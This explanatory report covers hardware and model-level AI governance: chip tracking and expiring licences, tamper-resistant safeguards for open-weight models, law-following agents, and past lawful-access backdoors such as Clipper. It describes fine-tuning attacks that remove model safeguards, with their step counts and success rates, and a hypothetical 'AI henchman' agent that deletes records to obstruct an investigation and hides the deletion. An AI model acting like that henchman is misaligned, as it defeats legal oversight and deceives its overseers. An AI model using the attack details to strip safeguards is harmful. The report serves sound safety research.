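Nvidia says the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a modest number for a company that runs hundreds of thousands in its own cloud business. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia didn't give a date for the new requirement or details of how auditors would verify location. It also notes that the number of enrolled chips doesn't measure how well the system catches diversion.

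Now that Nvidia's neocloud customers have to enrol, a missing report is a reason to investigate, which it was not when enrolment was optional. But the requirement does not bind a smuggler who buys the chips three sales later. Jacobs reports that the software, Fleet Intelligence, has no means of disabling a chip, so Nvidia cannot use it to shut down a chip it finds suspicious. Nvidia made this choice to head off fears of backdoors.

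### A licence that runs out

Offline licensing would supply the missing power to stop. Under this scheme a chip works only while it has a valid digital licence, and the overseer stops it by issuing no more. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* sets out the parts, from which the following sequence emerges:

1. A regulator or the chip's manufacturer writes a licence for one particular chip. It contains the chip's identity number, a number of its own, and the amount of computing that it permits. The issuer signs it with a private key.
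2. The operator loads the licence onto the chip. The chip needs no internet connection, which is why the method is called offline.
3. The chip checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer has placed in memory that nobody can change. It rejects forgeries and licences meant for other chips.
4. As the chip works, a counter in protected memory keeps track of how much of the allowance remains. It can count clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's calculations, or the energy consumed.
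5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the operator loads a new licence.

For a chip that runs at two billion cycles a second, a licence for 30 days of continuous work would allow about 5.2 quadrillion cycles. If the counter advances only while the chip is busy, an operator who uses the chip half the time can make the licence last 60 days. If thieves take the chip after ten days of continuous use, they get another 20 days of work from it before they need an issuer who will renew a stolen chip's licence. A one-day licence would limit them to a day of work at most, but a day's failure at the licensing office could then halt legitimate data centres. The right length depends on how quickly the overseer expects to learn of misuse and how much disruption it can risk.

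Licensing also protects privacy fairly well. The issuer learns that someone wants to renew a particular chip's license, and perhaps how quickly the last allowance ran out, but the chip sends no information about the work it does. CNAS stresses that chip governance needs neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure back doors.

Of the three mechanisms, this is the furthest from the market, though its components are familiar. Personal computers already check the signature on their firmware before they start, and CNAS says that some commercial products use hardware licences. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, perhaps within a year, to chips with certain fairly common security features. Nvidia's H100, on sale at the time, appeared to have them. But this version is only a design. A year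 later, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* still described research on licences for AI chips as nascent, and the monitoring software that Nvidia offers in 2026 does not include such licences.

Manufacturers have little reason to build in these controls, since few customers will pay extra for a chip that someone else can let expire. Advocates therefore propose offering manufacturers greater access to export markets in return. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes that the US Commerce Department allow larger exports to some countries if the chips earn a "High Security" certificate. CNAS suggests that the department promise export access in advance to firms that build in the features. Present controls block many sales by American firms, so the government could use permission to sell as compensation for the research. The proposal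 also fits the advocates' wider argument that officials ban whole classes of export partly because they can't distinguish a trustworthy buyer's chip from anyone else's after delivery.

### Designs for the next generation of chips

Proponents of firmware licences admit that a skilled attacker with physical access could concentrate on a single point of failure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading the check across the chip. The manufacturer would build thousands of small security blocks into the circuitry, and each would independently check that the chip had a current authorisation. If each block needed, say, 40,000 transistors, 5,000 blocks would use 200 million, about 0.1% of the roughly 208 billion on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. The bigger drawback would then be delay, because manufacturers cannot add the blocks to finished chips.

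Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are more ambitious than an off-switch, which enforces only the rule that a chip must have permission to run. A flexHEG could enforce rules written later. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on the website of the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, sets two conditions for the design. There must be no technically viable way to bypass the check without destroying the chip, and those in charge must be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

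*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how this might work. The AI chip and its memory sit in a sealed enclosure with a smaller chip called the guarantee processor. This processor can encrypt and sign data from the AI chip, so it can certify facts about a computation without disclosing the rest. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, the device erases its private key and can no longer sign anything. Designers could also have it blow microscopic fuses that permanently disable the AI chip. The guarantee processor could also enforce a set of rules on the AI chip.

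The second of these options matters only if the device must prevent forbidden computing. If an overseer just wants trustworthy reports, it's enough that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices undetected, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). That standard is easier to meet, but it requires someone to inspect the enclosures periodically.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect such guarantees to bring the greatest benefits between states. The guarantees they describe cover a chip's future use as well as its past use. For example, if two governments agreed not to train any model above a certain size, each could show the other signed records that its chips had taken part in no such run, and load a rule that would stop the chips from joining one. Neither would have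 to open its data centres or reveal its code. Some versions would also require several parties to approve any change to the rules, so that no government could change them alone.

None of this is close to a product. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which is sympathetic, calls flexHEGs conceptual and recommends work on simpler licences in the meantime. Licensing would provide a crude version of the "pause button" for dangerous AI development that the paper calls for, since regulators could pause training by issuing no new licences. Even if the engineering succeeds, every year of delay adds to the stock of chips without full guarantees. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that these guarantees would come mainly with new chips, while older ones would keep working for years with few or none.

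### Where and how much, but hardly what for

Even with a perfect mechanism, an overseer would not learn most of what it wants to know. A chip multiplies and adds numbers. If a hospital and a gang of fraudsters rent chips in the same building to run the same model, an overseer cannot tell from the arithmetic which is writing discharge notes and which is writing fraudulent letters. The proofs about training data that CNAS describes would reveal a little more. They might show that someone had trained a model on the genetic sequences of viruses, but a vaccine laboratory might do that too.

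Renting makes oversight harder still, because a chip's location no longer shows where its user is. As TecnoAndroid observes, a company can use computing power in another country without importing any components. The chips pass every location check because they haven't moved. The US Commerce Department tried to narrow this loophole with rules on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026, and Nvidia says it is applying them worldwide. Whether the rules work will depend on how well cloud companies check their customers, which relies more on identity papers and bank details than on chips.

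Advocates can reply that an overseer doesn't need to understand each computation if it can decide who may use the chips. Police can check the firm that buys explosives for a quarry and withdraw its permit without supervising every blast. Similarly, CNAS hopes that on-chip controls will allow rules that target particular users and uses in place of broad bans. An operator without a licence couldn't use the chips, whatever its purpose, and a licensed operator would risk losing its licence if it misused them.

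This reply works where misuse takes a lot of computing power. A government under sanctions that wants to train a leading model needs thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide and would be of little use once their licences lapsed. A criminal network that wants to run a large model for millions of victims may also need more computing power than it can get without a licence. The reply fails for a lone fraudster, who can generate his emails on a gaming computer. CNAS would apply its mechanisms mainly to data-centre chips, with at most some limited ones on consumer hardware if export controls extend to it. Licensing ordinary computers would burden many harmless owners to catch very few criminals. Chip controls therefore mainly constrain large operators, leaving small ones to be dealt with by the model's own restrictions or other defences.

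The reply also assumes that someone chooses the licence holders well and notices when one of them misuses its licence. As with the email fraud, the evidence against an operator usually has to come from outside the chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, asks whether technical controls in chips can replace enforcement by institutions. By CNAS's own account they can't entirely, because its scheme still needs a register of who owns each data-centre chip and, until tamper-proofing improves, inspectors to check some of the chips in person.

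## The case for making the model itself resist misuse

Safeguards on a provider's server or in data-centre chips cannot stop a lone fraudster who runs a downloaded model on a gaming computer. Any safeguard within the AI system that hinders him has to be in the file he downloads. Some researchers therefore want the model's weights to contain restrictions that remain even after someone tries to train them away. If they succeed, developers could publish capable models without giving everyone the most dangerous abilities.

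Making the model itself resist misuse would preserve the benefits of open release. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists greater transparency and less concentration of power among these benefits. A hospital could also run a protected model on its patients' records without sharing them with anyone else. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) adds a legal motive. Under American tort law, developers are expected to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a developer may be liable if strangers can easily adapt its model to cause serious damage.

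Most safeguards in open-weight models don't last long. Developers borrow them from hosted models, and according to Tamirisa and colleagues, a little fine-tuning (further training on a relatively small set of examples) removes them. Tamper resistance is the effort needed to remove a safeguard from a model or chip that the operator holds. For models, researchers often measure it in training steps, each of which adjusts the weights slightly after a batch of examples.

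### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as training that suppresses what it knows about a dangerous subject, and then repeats a cycle:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy as an attacker might.
2. Measure how well the safeguard survived in the copy.
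3. Adjust the original so that the same attack would do less damage to the safeguard, while correcting any loss of ordinary ability.

In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_TR is a penalty that is high if the attack has defeated the safeguard and low if the safeguard has held, and E is the average over many attacks. L_retain is the penalty for lost ability, which rises if the model gets worse at predicting harmless text or if its internal calculations on that text drift away from the original model's. The two λs set how much each penalty counts. Without L_retain the problem would be trivial, since a model with random weights resists tampering perfectly but is useless.

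The results depend heavily on how L_TR defines success. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried an earlier approach, which was to make the attacker's errors as large as possible. The errors rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again, so the attack was only delayed. They did better by rewarding uncertainty, so that after an attack the model would give all possible next words about the same probability on the dangerous subject. With enough rounds of this training, the simulated attacker made little progress at any point.

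The researchers tested TAR on an open-weight Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. Training took 750 rounds, with simulated attacks of 64 steps each. They then tried 26 real fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity version and 24 on each of the others, usually of 500 steps but sometimes up to 5,000. The knowledge test has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. Its questions cover expert knowledge close to weapons work but are not themselves hazardous.

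| Restricted subject | Knowledge, undefended | Knowledge after attack, best of four other safeguards | Knowledge after attack, TAR | Ordinary ability, undefended | Ordinary ability, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

On average, the attacks recovered little of the restricted knowledge, but TAR lowered the model's ordinary ability by 10.6 percentage points. Few people would choose it over an unprotected model of the same size, so a developer would need a reason other than market demand to use TAR.

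TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. After five attacks, an average of 72.5% of harmful test requests succeeded with the ordinary model and 62 or 64% with the protected one (the paper gives both figures). The protected model's score for conversation fell from 8.1 to 6.3. TAR was also less effective against some attacks that differed from those in its training, and independent tests have been less favourable than the developers' own.

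### Knowledge the model never learns

TAR suppresses knowledge that a model already has, while O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep the model from acquiring it. They argue that later training tends to change a model only superficially, so an attacker can recover the knowledge underneath.

Their filter has two stages. First, a word search flags every document that contains at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, such as "pathogen". About 92% of documents pass without being flagged. A small language model, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, then scores the flagged documents so that the harmless ones can be returned to the training data. The filter used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

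The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For one version, the team used only the word search, which removed 8 to 9% of the documents. For another, the team used the second stage in the final phase of training, removing about 5% of the documents in that phase. Neither version did measurably worse on unrelated subjects.

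The team then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. They also still lacked the knowledge after the kind of harmless fine-tuning companies do to adapt a model to their business, which can accidentally damage other safeguards.

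O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not very much. The run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia chips and used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Anyone who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands. The researchers think good training text may be harder to get. The research collection they used, together with its companion collections and tests, cost more than $200,000 to make, and assembling truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. But nobody has established how much of that material an attacker would need.

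A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in a document. Combining the filter with a second safeguard reduced this problem, though no combination withstood every attack the team tried. The team also taught the models false biology during training, hoping to make them harder to correct later. This brought no convincing benefit, and fine-tuning on the false material often raised the filtered models' scores.

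These are small models, and the team did not try to match the best models of similar size. The evidence also comes from multiple-choice tests, whose scores are easy to misread. On the biology test that Tamirisa and colleagues used, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and ran a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

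Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes less robust. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas abusive behaviour requires no specific knowledge. If they are right, filtering could keep rare laboratory techniques out of a model, but it would not stop the model from writing the fraudster's emails, which need only ordinary English and a rough idea of how offices work.

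### Retraining that ruins the model

A self-degrading model becomes useless when someone retrains it for harm. *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) credits Peter Henderson and colleagues with introducing the idea in 2023 and presents a version called SEAM.

For any set of examples, training software can calculate which small change to the weights would most reduce the model's errors. Call this change a for harmful examples and b for harmless ones. In an ordinary model, an attacker can make change a over and over without losing much general ability. SEAM adds a penalty equal to the cosine of the angle between a and b, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. As training lowers the penalty, the two changes come to oppose each other, so each step an attacker takes towards harmful answers makes the model worse at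 harmless tasks. SEAM also makes harmful answers less likely to begin with, so an attacker needs more steps and damages the model more. A further term in the training keeps the model's refusals coherent.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on models with three to eight billion weights. It lowered the average score of their main model, the seven-billion-weight Llama 2, on four general tests only from 51.6 to 50.8. Honest users could still fine-tune the model about as well as the original, with slightly worse results in mathematics and better ones in following instructions. The standard attack fine-tuned the model on 1,000 harmful examples for 250 steps. The model kept refusing harmful requests after mild attacks. Its general score fell below 30 after the most intense ones, which is close to guessing on some of the tests.

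Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if more than 10% of the model's output is harmful by their measure while its general score stays above 30. No attack in their main series succeeded. In a separate test, they attacked with kinds of harm they had left out of SEAM's training. One attack reached 11.7% with general ability almost intact, which would count as a success by the same standard, although the undefended model reached 27.1%.

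The 250 steps are far fewer than the 10,000 in the filtering study, and the attacks differ too much to compare directly. Wang and colleagues tried several attacks designed with the trap in mind, but they leave more specialised attacks and tests on very large models to future work. The trap is also a limited deterrent because an attacker who triggers it ruins only one copy of the model and can download another.

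### An agent that refuses illegal orders

An AI agent that can send payments, run programs or delete files can do harm through its actions as well as its answers. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that agents in high-stakes settings should refuse to break the law even if their principal, the person they work for, orders them to. They contrast such an agent, which is loyal within legal limits, with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when that suits its principal.

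Older proposals of this sort usually assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models can increasingly work from the text of the law. In tests from 2023, GPT-4 applied legal rules correctly 82.2% of the time, though models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. An agent can look up a rule it can't recall, and models have improved a good deal since then.

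Suppose a federal agency has asked a chemical company for its records of a leak, and the plant manager orders the company's AI agent to delete the inspection reports. A henchman would delete them if it judged the risk of discovery low enough, and might also hide the deletion. A law-following agent would refuse and continue its other work. But the proposal requires only refusal, and if the agent tells nobody about the order, the manager can still delete the reports by hand.

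In the United States, section 1519 of title 18 of the federal code makes it a crime to knowingly destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation. O'Keefe and colleagues haven't decided exactly which laws an agent should have to follow, but they would start with central parts of constitutional, criminal and tort law and would not insist on every minor rule. Even a short list of such laws would surely include the ban on obstruction of justice.

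Section 1519 depends on intent, and people disagree about whether a program can have intent. In their examples, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a human who did the same thing would probably be breaking the law. They would also place legal duties directly on AI agents without making them legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, regards this as the proposal's central innovation.

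The agent also needs a way to decide what the law means. If it relies on its own reading, it may reach eccentric conclusions and act on them. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule, which leaves authority with judges. But the prediction has to exclude improper ways of winning. Otherwise the agent could conclude that deleting the reports was legal because no court would convict the manager once they were gone. Giving judges this role is also risky, since one judge's ruling might change the behaviour of every law-following agent at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a panel of randomly chosen judges should be the first to hear disputes about the law that governs agents.

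The case is harder if the agency hasn't asked for anything yet. Say the manager orders the agent to delete all email more than two years old, in line with company policy, and the agent can see that one message mentions a worker's complaint to the agency. Section 1519 also covers records destroyed in contemplation of an investigation, so the deletion could be criminal or routine, depending largely on the manager's reasons. The agent can ask about those reasons, but the manager may lie. A cautious agent would set the doubtful messages aside and ask the company's lawyer. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents to consult lawyers in some cases, but think that asking about every legal question would make agents much less efficient. They are open to letting an agent run some legal risk, but don't settle how much. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on questions like these, and the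 Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises their ideas without claiming a consensus.

If the company runs the agent from downloaded weights, it can try to train the refusals away. Obeying the law is a form of behaviour, so filtering probably wouldn't protect it. TAR might, but its results for refusals were weak. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider measures outside the model. Chips might run only agents certified as law-following, and government agents might refuse to deal with uncertified ones. Such measures could make a henchman less useful, but the protection would then depend on chip makers and certifiers as well as the weights.

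### The same ability for good and bad ends

Shevlane objects to holding back part of a model because the same ability usually serves both good and bad ends, and that objection applies here too. A model that lacks information about how viruses spread, for instance, is little help in developing a vaccine. Some critics go further and deny that safety is a property of a model at all.

One reply is that the missing knowledge can be restored for the people who should have it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model's ability to use documents is an advantage when the model runs on a provider's server. The provider could open a library of sensitive material to vetted researchers only. With an open-weight model, a vaccine laboratory could supply its own papers, but so could anyone else who had them. O'Brien and colleagues answer that a person who can search for such material could use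 it without the model, so the model probably adds little. This argument is less convincing for a novice who can find a technical paper but can't follow it.

Another reply is that a model's willingness to give harmful answers may be separable from the knowledge behind them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) argues that models produce such answers through one mechanism shared across types of harm. If so, a developer might remove the mechanism and keep most of the knowledge. In one test, the researchers compared ordinary models with versions that had some weights pruned. After harmless fine-tuning, an eight-billion-weight Llama model scored 0.300 for harmfulness and its pruned version 0.036. Pruning helped less in two Qwen models, cutting the score from 0.204 to 0.083 at 14 billion weights and from 0.224 to 0.153 at 32 billion. Protection that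 kept shrinking as models grew would be a serious problem, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

Law-following AI avoids the objection differently, by restricting particular acts. The agent can still delete files and refuses only when deletion would be illegal. This spares honest users, provided the agent knows enough about the circumstances to tell legal deletions from illegal ones.

Cybersecurity is the harder case for restrictions on knowledge, as it is for classifiers. TAR caused a smaller loss in the cybersecurity test, 7.5 points, but that is only limited reassurance. Tamirisa and colleagues measured ordinary ability on subjects unrelated to the restricted one, so the figure doesn't include what a security engineer would lose.

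## The case against built-in access for an overseer

Hosted access and many chip controls, unlike a restriction in the weights, leave someone with power over a system after delivery. Many security engineers distrust such power no matter who holds it. If a designer builds an entrance for the police or a regulator, thieves and foreign spies can try to use it too, and the extra machinery gives them more faults to exploit. Engineers developed this objection long before anyone applied it to AI, in disputes over lawful access, a technical way for authorities with legal permission to reach data or systems otherwise closed to them.

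### The Clipper chip

In 1992 the American telephone company AT&T announced a device that encrypted calls and fitted between a telephone and its handset. The US government worried that criminals would use it to escape wiretaps. Blaze (2011), who worked in AT&T's research division at the time, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, which AT&T agreed to use. The White House announced the scheme on 16 April 1993 as a voluntary programme to improve telephone privacy while meeting "the legitimate needs of law enforcement", according to a report by the computing society ACM (1994).

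The scheme relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of the key to somebody's encrypted data. Its central part was the Clipper chip, which was tamper-resistant and encrypted calls with Skipjack, a secret method designed by the NSA. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit session key. Each chip also had its own permanent unit key, which was held in escrow. Before the conversation began, the chip sent a short package of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the session key encrypted with the unit key. The chip encrypted the whole package with a "family key" shared by all the chips.

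Two escrow agencies each held a share of every unit key. If a key were the four binary digits 1011, for example, one agency might get four random digits, such as 0110, and the other would then get 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the first share differ. Comparing the two shares in the same way gives back 1011, but neither agency could learn anything about the key from its own share, because each share is compatible with every possible key.

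To listen to a call, the police would have had to:

1. intercept the call and its access field;
2. decrypt the field with the family key and read the serial number;
3. give the serial number to both agencies and receive the two shares;
4. combine the shares into the unit key, use that to recover the session key, and decrypt the call.

Splitting the key protected users against a single corrupt agency. But once the police had combined the shares, they could decrypt every call the chip encrypted. Only rules and procedures could limit them to the calls named in a warrant.

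The government could offer companies strong commercial incentives to adopt Clipper. American law treated encryption as a munition, so manufacturers needed a licence to export it, but they could export products with Clipper freely. The government also promised to buy many of AT&T's new telephone devices, which cost over $1,000 each. Even so, no other company produced a full product based on the system. Clipper required special hardware, while software encryption was becoming almost free. Critics asked why anyone should trust a secret cipher, and why criminals would choose a telephone that the government had announced it could tap.

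Clipper also had a technical flaw. In 1994 Blaze showed that people could use its encryption while leaving the government without a usable key. The government's standards institute, NIST (1994), replied that the scheme had met its basic design objective and remained the only technology of its kind. Clipper lasted only until 1996, and the government gave up on key escrow more generally by the end of the decade. Blaze thinks that his paper may have hastened this, but that a sounder chip would also have failed because of its cost and because a growing database of keys would have been attractive to eavesdroppers.

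The danger that criminals would take over Clipper's built-in access remained hypothetical. The flaw Blaze found let users evade the overseer but didn't help outsiders spy on them. Clipper is therefore better evidence that the intended targets may evade built-in access than that criminals will take it over.

### *Keys Under Doormats*

The dispute revived in 2014 and 2015, when the FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, called for access to encrypted messages and devices. Comey said he wanted a "front door" governed by court orders, and he argued that companies should plan for it at the design stage because adding it later would be less secure. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) was the best-known reply, written by fifteen computer scientists and security experts, many of whom had analysed key escrow together in 1997. They accepted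 that police may carry out lawful surveillance, but identified three problems with engineering every system to guarantee it.

Guaranteed access would undo recent improvements in security. With forward secrecy, a service uses a new key for each exchange and deletes it right after, so a thief who breaks in later can't read earlier messages. Escrow requires a long-lived key that can still open them. The further back the police can read, the more messages are exposed if that key is stolen. Many services also use one key both to keep a message secret and to prove who sent it, so anyone holding a copy could forge messages as well as read them.

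Built-in access also adds complexity. Each new feature of a program can interact with the others in unexpected ways, and hundreds of thousands of developers would have to build and test the access feature. It would also be hard to test properly because it is supposed to work in secret. Abelson and colleagues report that when the NSA examined telephone switches built to meet government wiretap rules, it found security problems in every switch submitted.

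Finally, built-in access concentrates risk, because anyone who steals a key that opens everything can read all the data. Engineers normally keep such keys offline or divide them among several people, but police who want data quickly need the keys to be readily available. The same danger exists without encryption. Chinese agents who broke into Google's systems reached its database of surveillance targets, presumably to find out whom the American authorities were watching.

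Abelson and colleagues think legal jurisdiction may be a greater obstacle than any of these. If a British company's messaging app has users in China, must the company give the Chinese police access? Would French and German organisations buy a system that the US government could access?

Law enforcement has wrongly predicted before that encryption would defeat wiretaps. In 1992 an FBI unit warned that within three years the police would be able to understand no more than 40% of their wiretaps. Blaze, writing in 2011, found that in the latest official count the police had encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it had never prevented them from getting evidence. He attributes this partly to other ways of reaching a suspect's data, since the unencrypted text usually exists on some computer. But these figures don't show how much encryption hinders the police today, because they predate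 the spread of encrypted messaging on phones and leave out cases where investigators expected encryption and never sought a wiretap.

Officials also thought the engineering problem might be solvable. Preneel's *The ongoing crypto wars* quotes a later FBI director, Christopher Wray, who argued in 2018 that an industry able to develop driverless cars should be able to combine security with court-ordered access. Abelson and colleagues had asked for a concrete design that outsiders could examine, and advised legislators to reject proposals for such access until someone produced one. Their argument is strongest against a broad mandate that covers every product and gives thousands of police forces rapid access. A narrower mechanism might avoid some of the problems, so it has to be judged on its details.

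### Wiretap systems turned against their owners

For about ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people tapped the mobile phones of much of the Greek government. The victims included the prime minister, the ministers of defence and justice, the mayor of Athens and an employee of the US embassy. All were customers of Vodafone Greece, whose telephone switches had a built-in function for lawful wiretaps. The intruders had planted software that used this function to tap the phones.

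The operation was discovered by accident. On 24 January 2005 one of the switches produced error messages about undelivered texts, and Vodafone asked the manufacturer, Ericsson, to find out why. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007), the illegal software was eventually found in four switches. Spinellis, who co-wrote the article, adds that logging and proper procedures were severely lacking. Better management might have exposed the taps sooner, but without the wiretap function the intruders would have had to build their own.

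The most direct American precedent for a law that makes designers build in access is the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telephone carriers to be able to carry out wiretaps. Thirty years later, hackers whom US officials linked to China broke into several carriers in a campaign called Salt Typhoon. In November 2024 the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced that the hackers had stolen call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information that was the subject of court-ordered police requests.

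Officials have since counted at least nine carriers among the victims and say the theft included telephone audio intercepts. But Herald Business' *Congress says regulatory gaps let Chinese hackers into US telecom networks* reports that the hackers used weaknesses in ordinary network equipment, so they don't seem to have got in through the wiretap systems. The carriers were vulnerable in other ways too. Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*, describes a 2022 report to CISA that found "major structural vulnerabilities" in American networks. CISA withheld the report from the public for four years.

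Salt Typhoon supports the engineers' argument less directly than Athens does, because the hackers would probably have stolen many call records even if CALEA had never existed. The case does support the warning about concentrated targets, because a foreign intelligence service can use material gathered for the police to learn whom the police suspect.

Attackers can also target an overseer's own systems. On 17 February 2026 the FBI noticed unusual activity on a network that *FBI investigating 'suspicious' cyber activities on critical surveillance network* (Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2026) linked to managing wiretaps and surveillance warrants. *FBI Warns Congress* (Thomas, 2026) reports that intruders got in through an outside supplier. The system held records of whom suspects had contacted and personal details of people under investigation, but not the content of their conversations. The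 FBI still classified the breach as a "major incident". Unnamed officials suspected China, though in early March it was unclear whether the breach was connected to Salt Typhoon.

American regulators have disagreed about whether carriers' duty to enable wiretaps comes with a wider duty to secure their networks. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that CALEA requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. The FCC (2025) withdrew that ruling in November, saying it had misread the law. TechSpot reports that the vote was 2–1 along party lines, and that the chairman, Brendan Carr, thought the earlier reading stretched a wiretap law into a general cybersecurity law. Carriers must still make interception possible, but the FCC no longer reads CALEA as requiring them to secure their networks as a whole. A legislature that wanted built-in access to AI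 systems would have to decide on the duty to provide access and the duty to secure the systems together.

### Nvidia and the H20

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under American export limits. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely (Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). The statement Schneier quotes includes no technical evidence for this. American researchers had proposed such features, but that doesn't show that any chip on sale has them.

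Nvidia denied the claim in a post in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. A kill switch, or shutdown capability, is the technical ability to stop a deployed system or cut off its users. Nvidia argued that building one into a chip would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", since it would create a single point of failure that could disable the whole system. Hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and data centres all use the company's chips. Nvidia cited Clipper as a precedent, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

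Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that Nvidia also used the post to urge American policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips through hardware. The Chip Security Act was one of the measures then before Congress. TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* describes another proposal, which combined location checks with restrictions on whether a chip could start. The warning about kill switches fits the startup restrictions much better than the location checks.

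Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales to protect when it opposed such rules, but this doesn't make the security argument wrong. The H20 dispute also illustrates the question of trust that Abelson and colleagues raised. Nvidia could tell Chinese customers that its chips had no shutdown function. If American law required one, Nvidia could promise only that nobody would misuse it. Supporters of export controls may not mind losing customers in China, but buyers in India or France could have the same worry.

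### What a thief would gain

Advocates of chip controls reply that most of their proposals are nothing like a wiretap. A location check, for example, reads none of the operator's data and disables nothing. They also point out that software updates already give vendors power comparable to what critics fear. One test of these replies is what an intruder could do after taking over the overseer's keys and servers.

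| Mechanism | Could the intruder read the operator's data? | Could the intruder stop the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Escrowed key, as in Clipper | Yes | No |
| Location check | No, but it reveals where the chips are | No |
| Expiring licence | No | Yes, as licences run out |
| Remote shutdown command | No | Yes, at once |
| Vendor's software updates | Possibly, through an altered update | Possibly, through an altered update |
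| Hosted access | Yes, including any stored records | Yes |
| Restriction in the weights | No | No |

The first reply largely succeeds for location checks. The private key in a chip signs messages and can't decrypt anybody's files. Someone who stole it could pass off another device as that chip, which would undermine export controls but wouldn't expose the owner's work. But the system's records would still be worth stealing. The FBI's breach was serious even though the stolen data would have contained no conversations, and a map of a country's AI data centres would interest its enemies. Any monitoring program can also have faults, so the second problem Abelson and colleagues described is smaller here but doesn't disappear.

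None of this helps with a mechanism that stops chips, but an attack on licensing could do damage more slowly than a stolen shutdown key. Suppose chips run continuously on 30-day licences whose expiry dates are spread evenly over the month. If an attacker disabled the licensing office, about one chip in thirty would stop each day, so the office would have some time to recover. An attacker with a shutdown key could stop them all on the first day. A stolen licence-signing key is less dangerous in this respect, because the thief could use it to grant permission but not to withdraw it. To stop chips, the thief would have to prevent the real office from renewing licences.

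Some of the reasons for distrusting police access apply less strongly to licences. A regulator that renews licences monthly doesn't need immediate access to its signing key. It could keep the key offline and require several officials to use it together, which Abelson and colleagues thought impractical for urgent police requests. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so there would be far fewer designs to test. An overseer that wants to stop an attack within minutes would lose some of these advantages, because it would need a key that is always available.

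The comparison with software updates exposes a weakness in Nvidia's position. Anyone who stole the key a vendor uses to sign its updates might be able to distribute a harmful one. Keys have been stolen from other companies, and Abelson and colleagues mention that the malicious programs Stuxnet and Duqu 2 relied on signing keys issued to legitimate firms. Nvidia accepts the risk of updates, so it can hardly argue that every form of central control over a customer's machine is intolerable.

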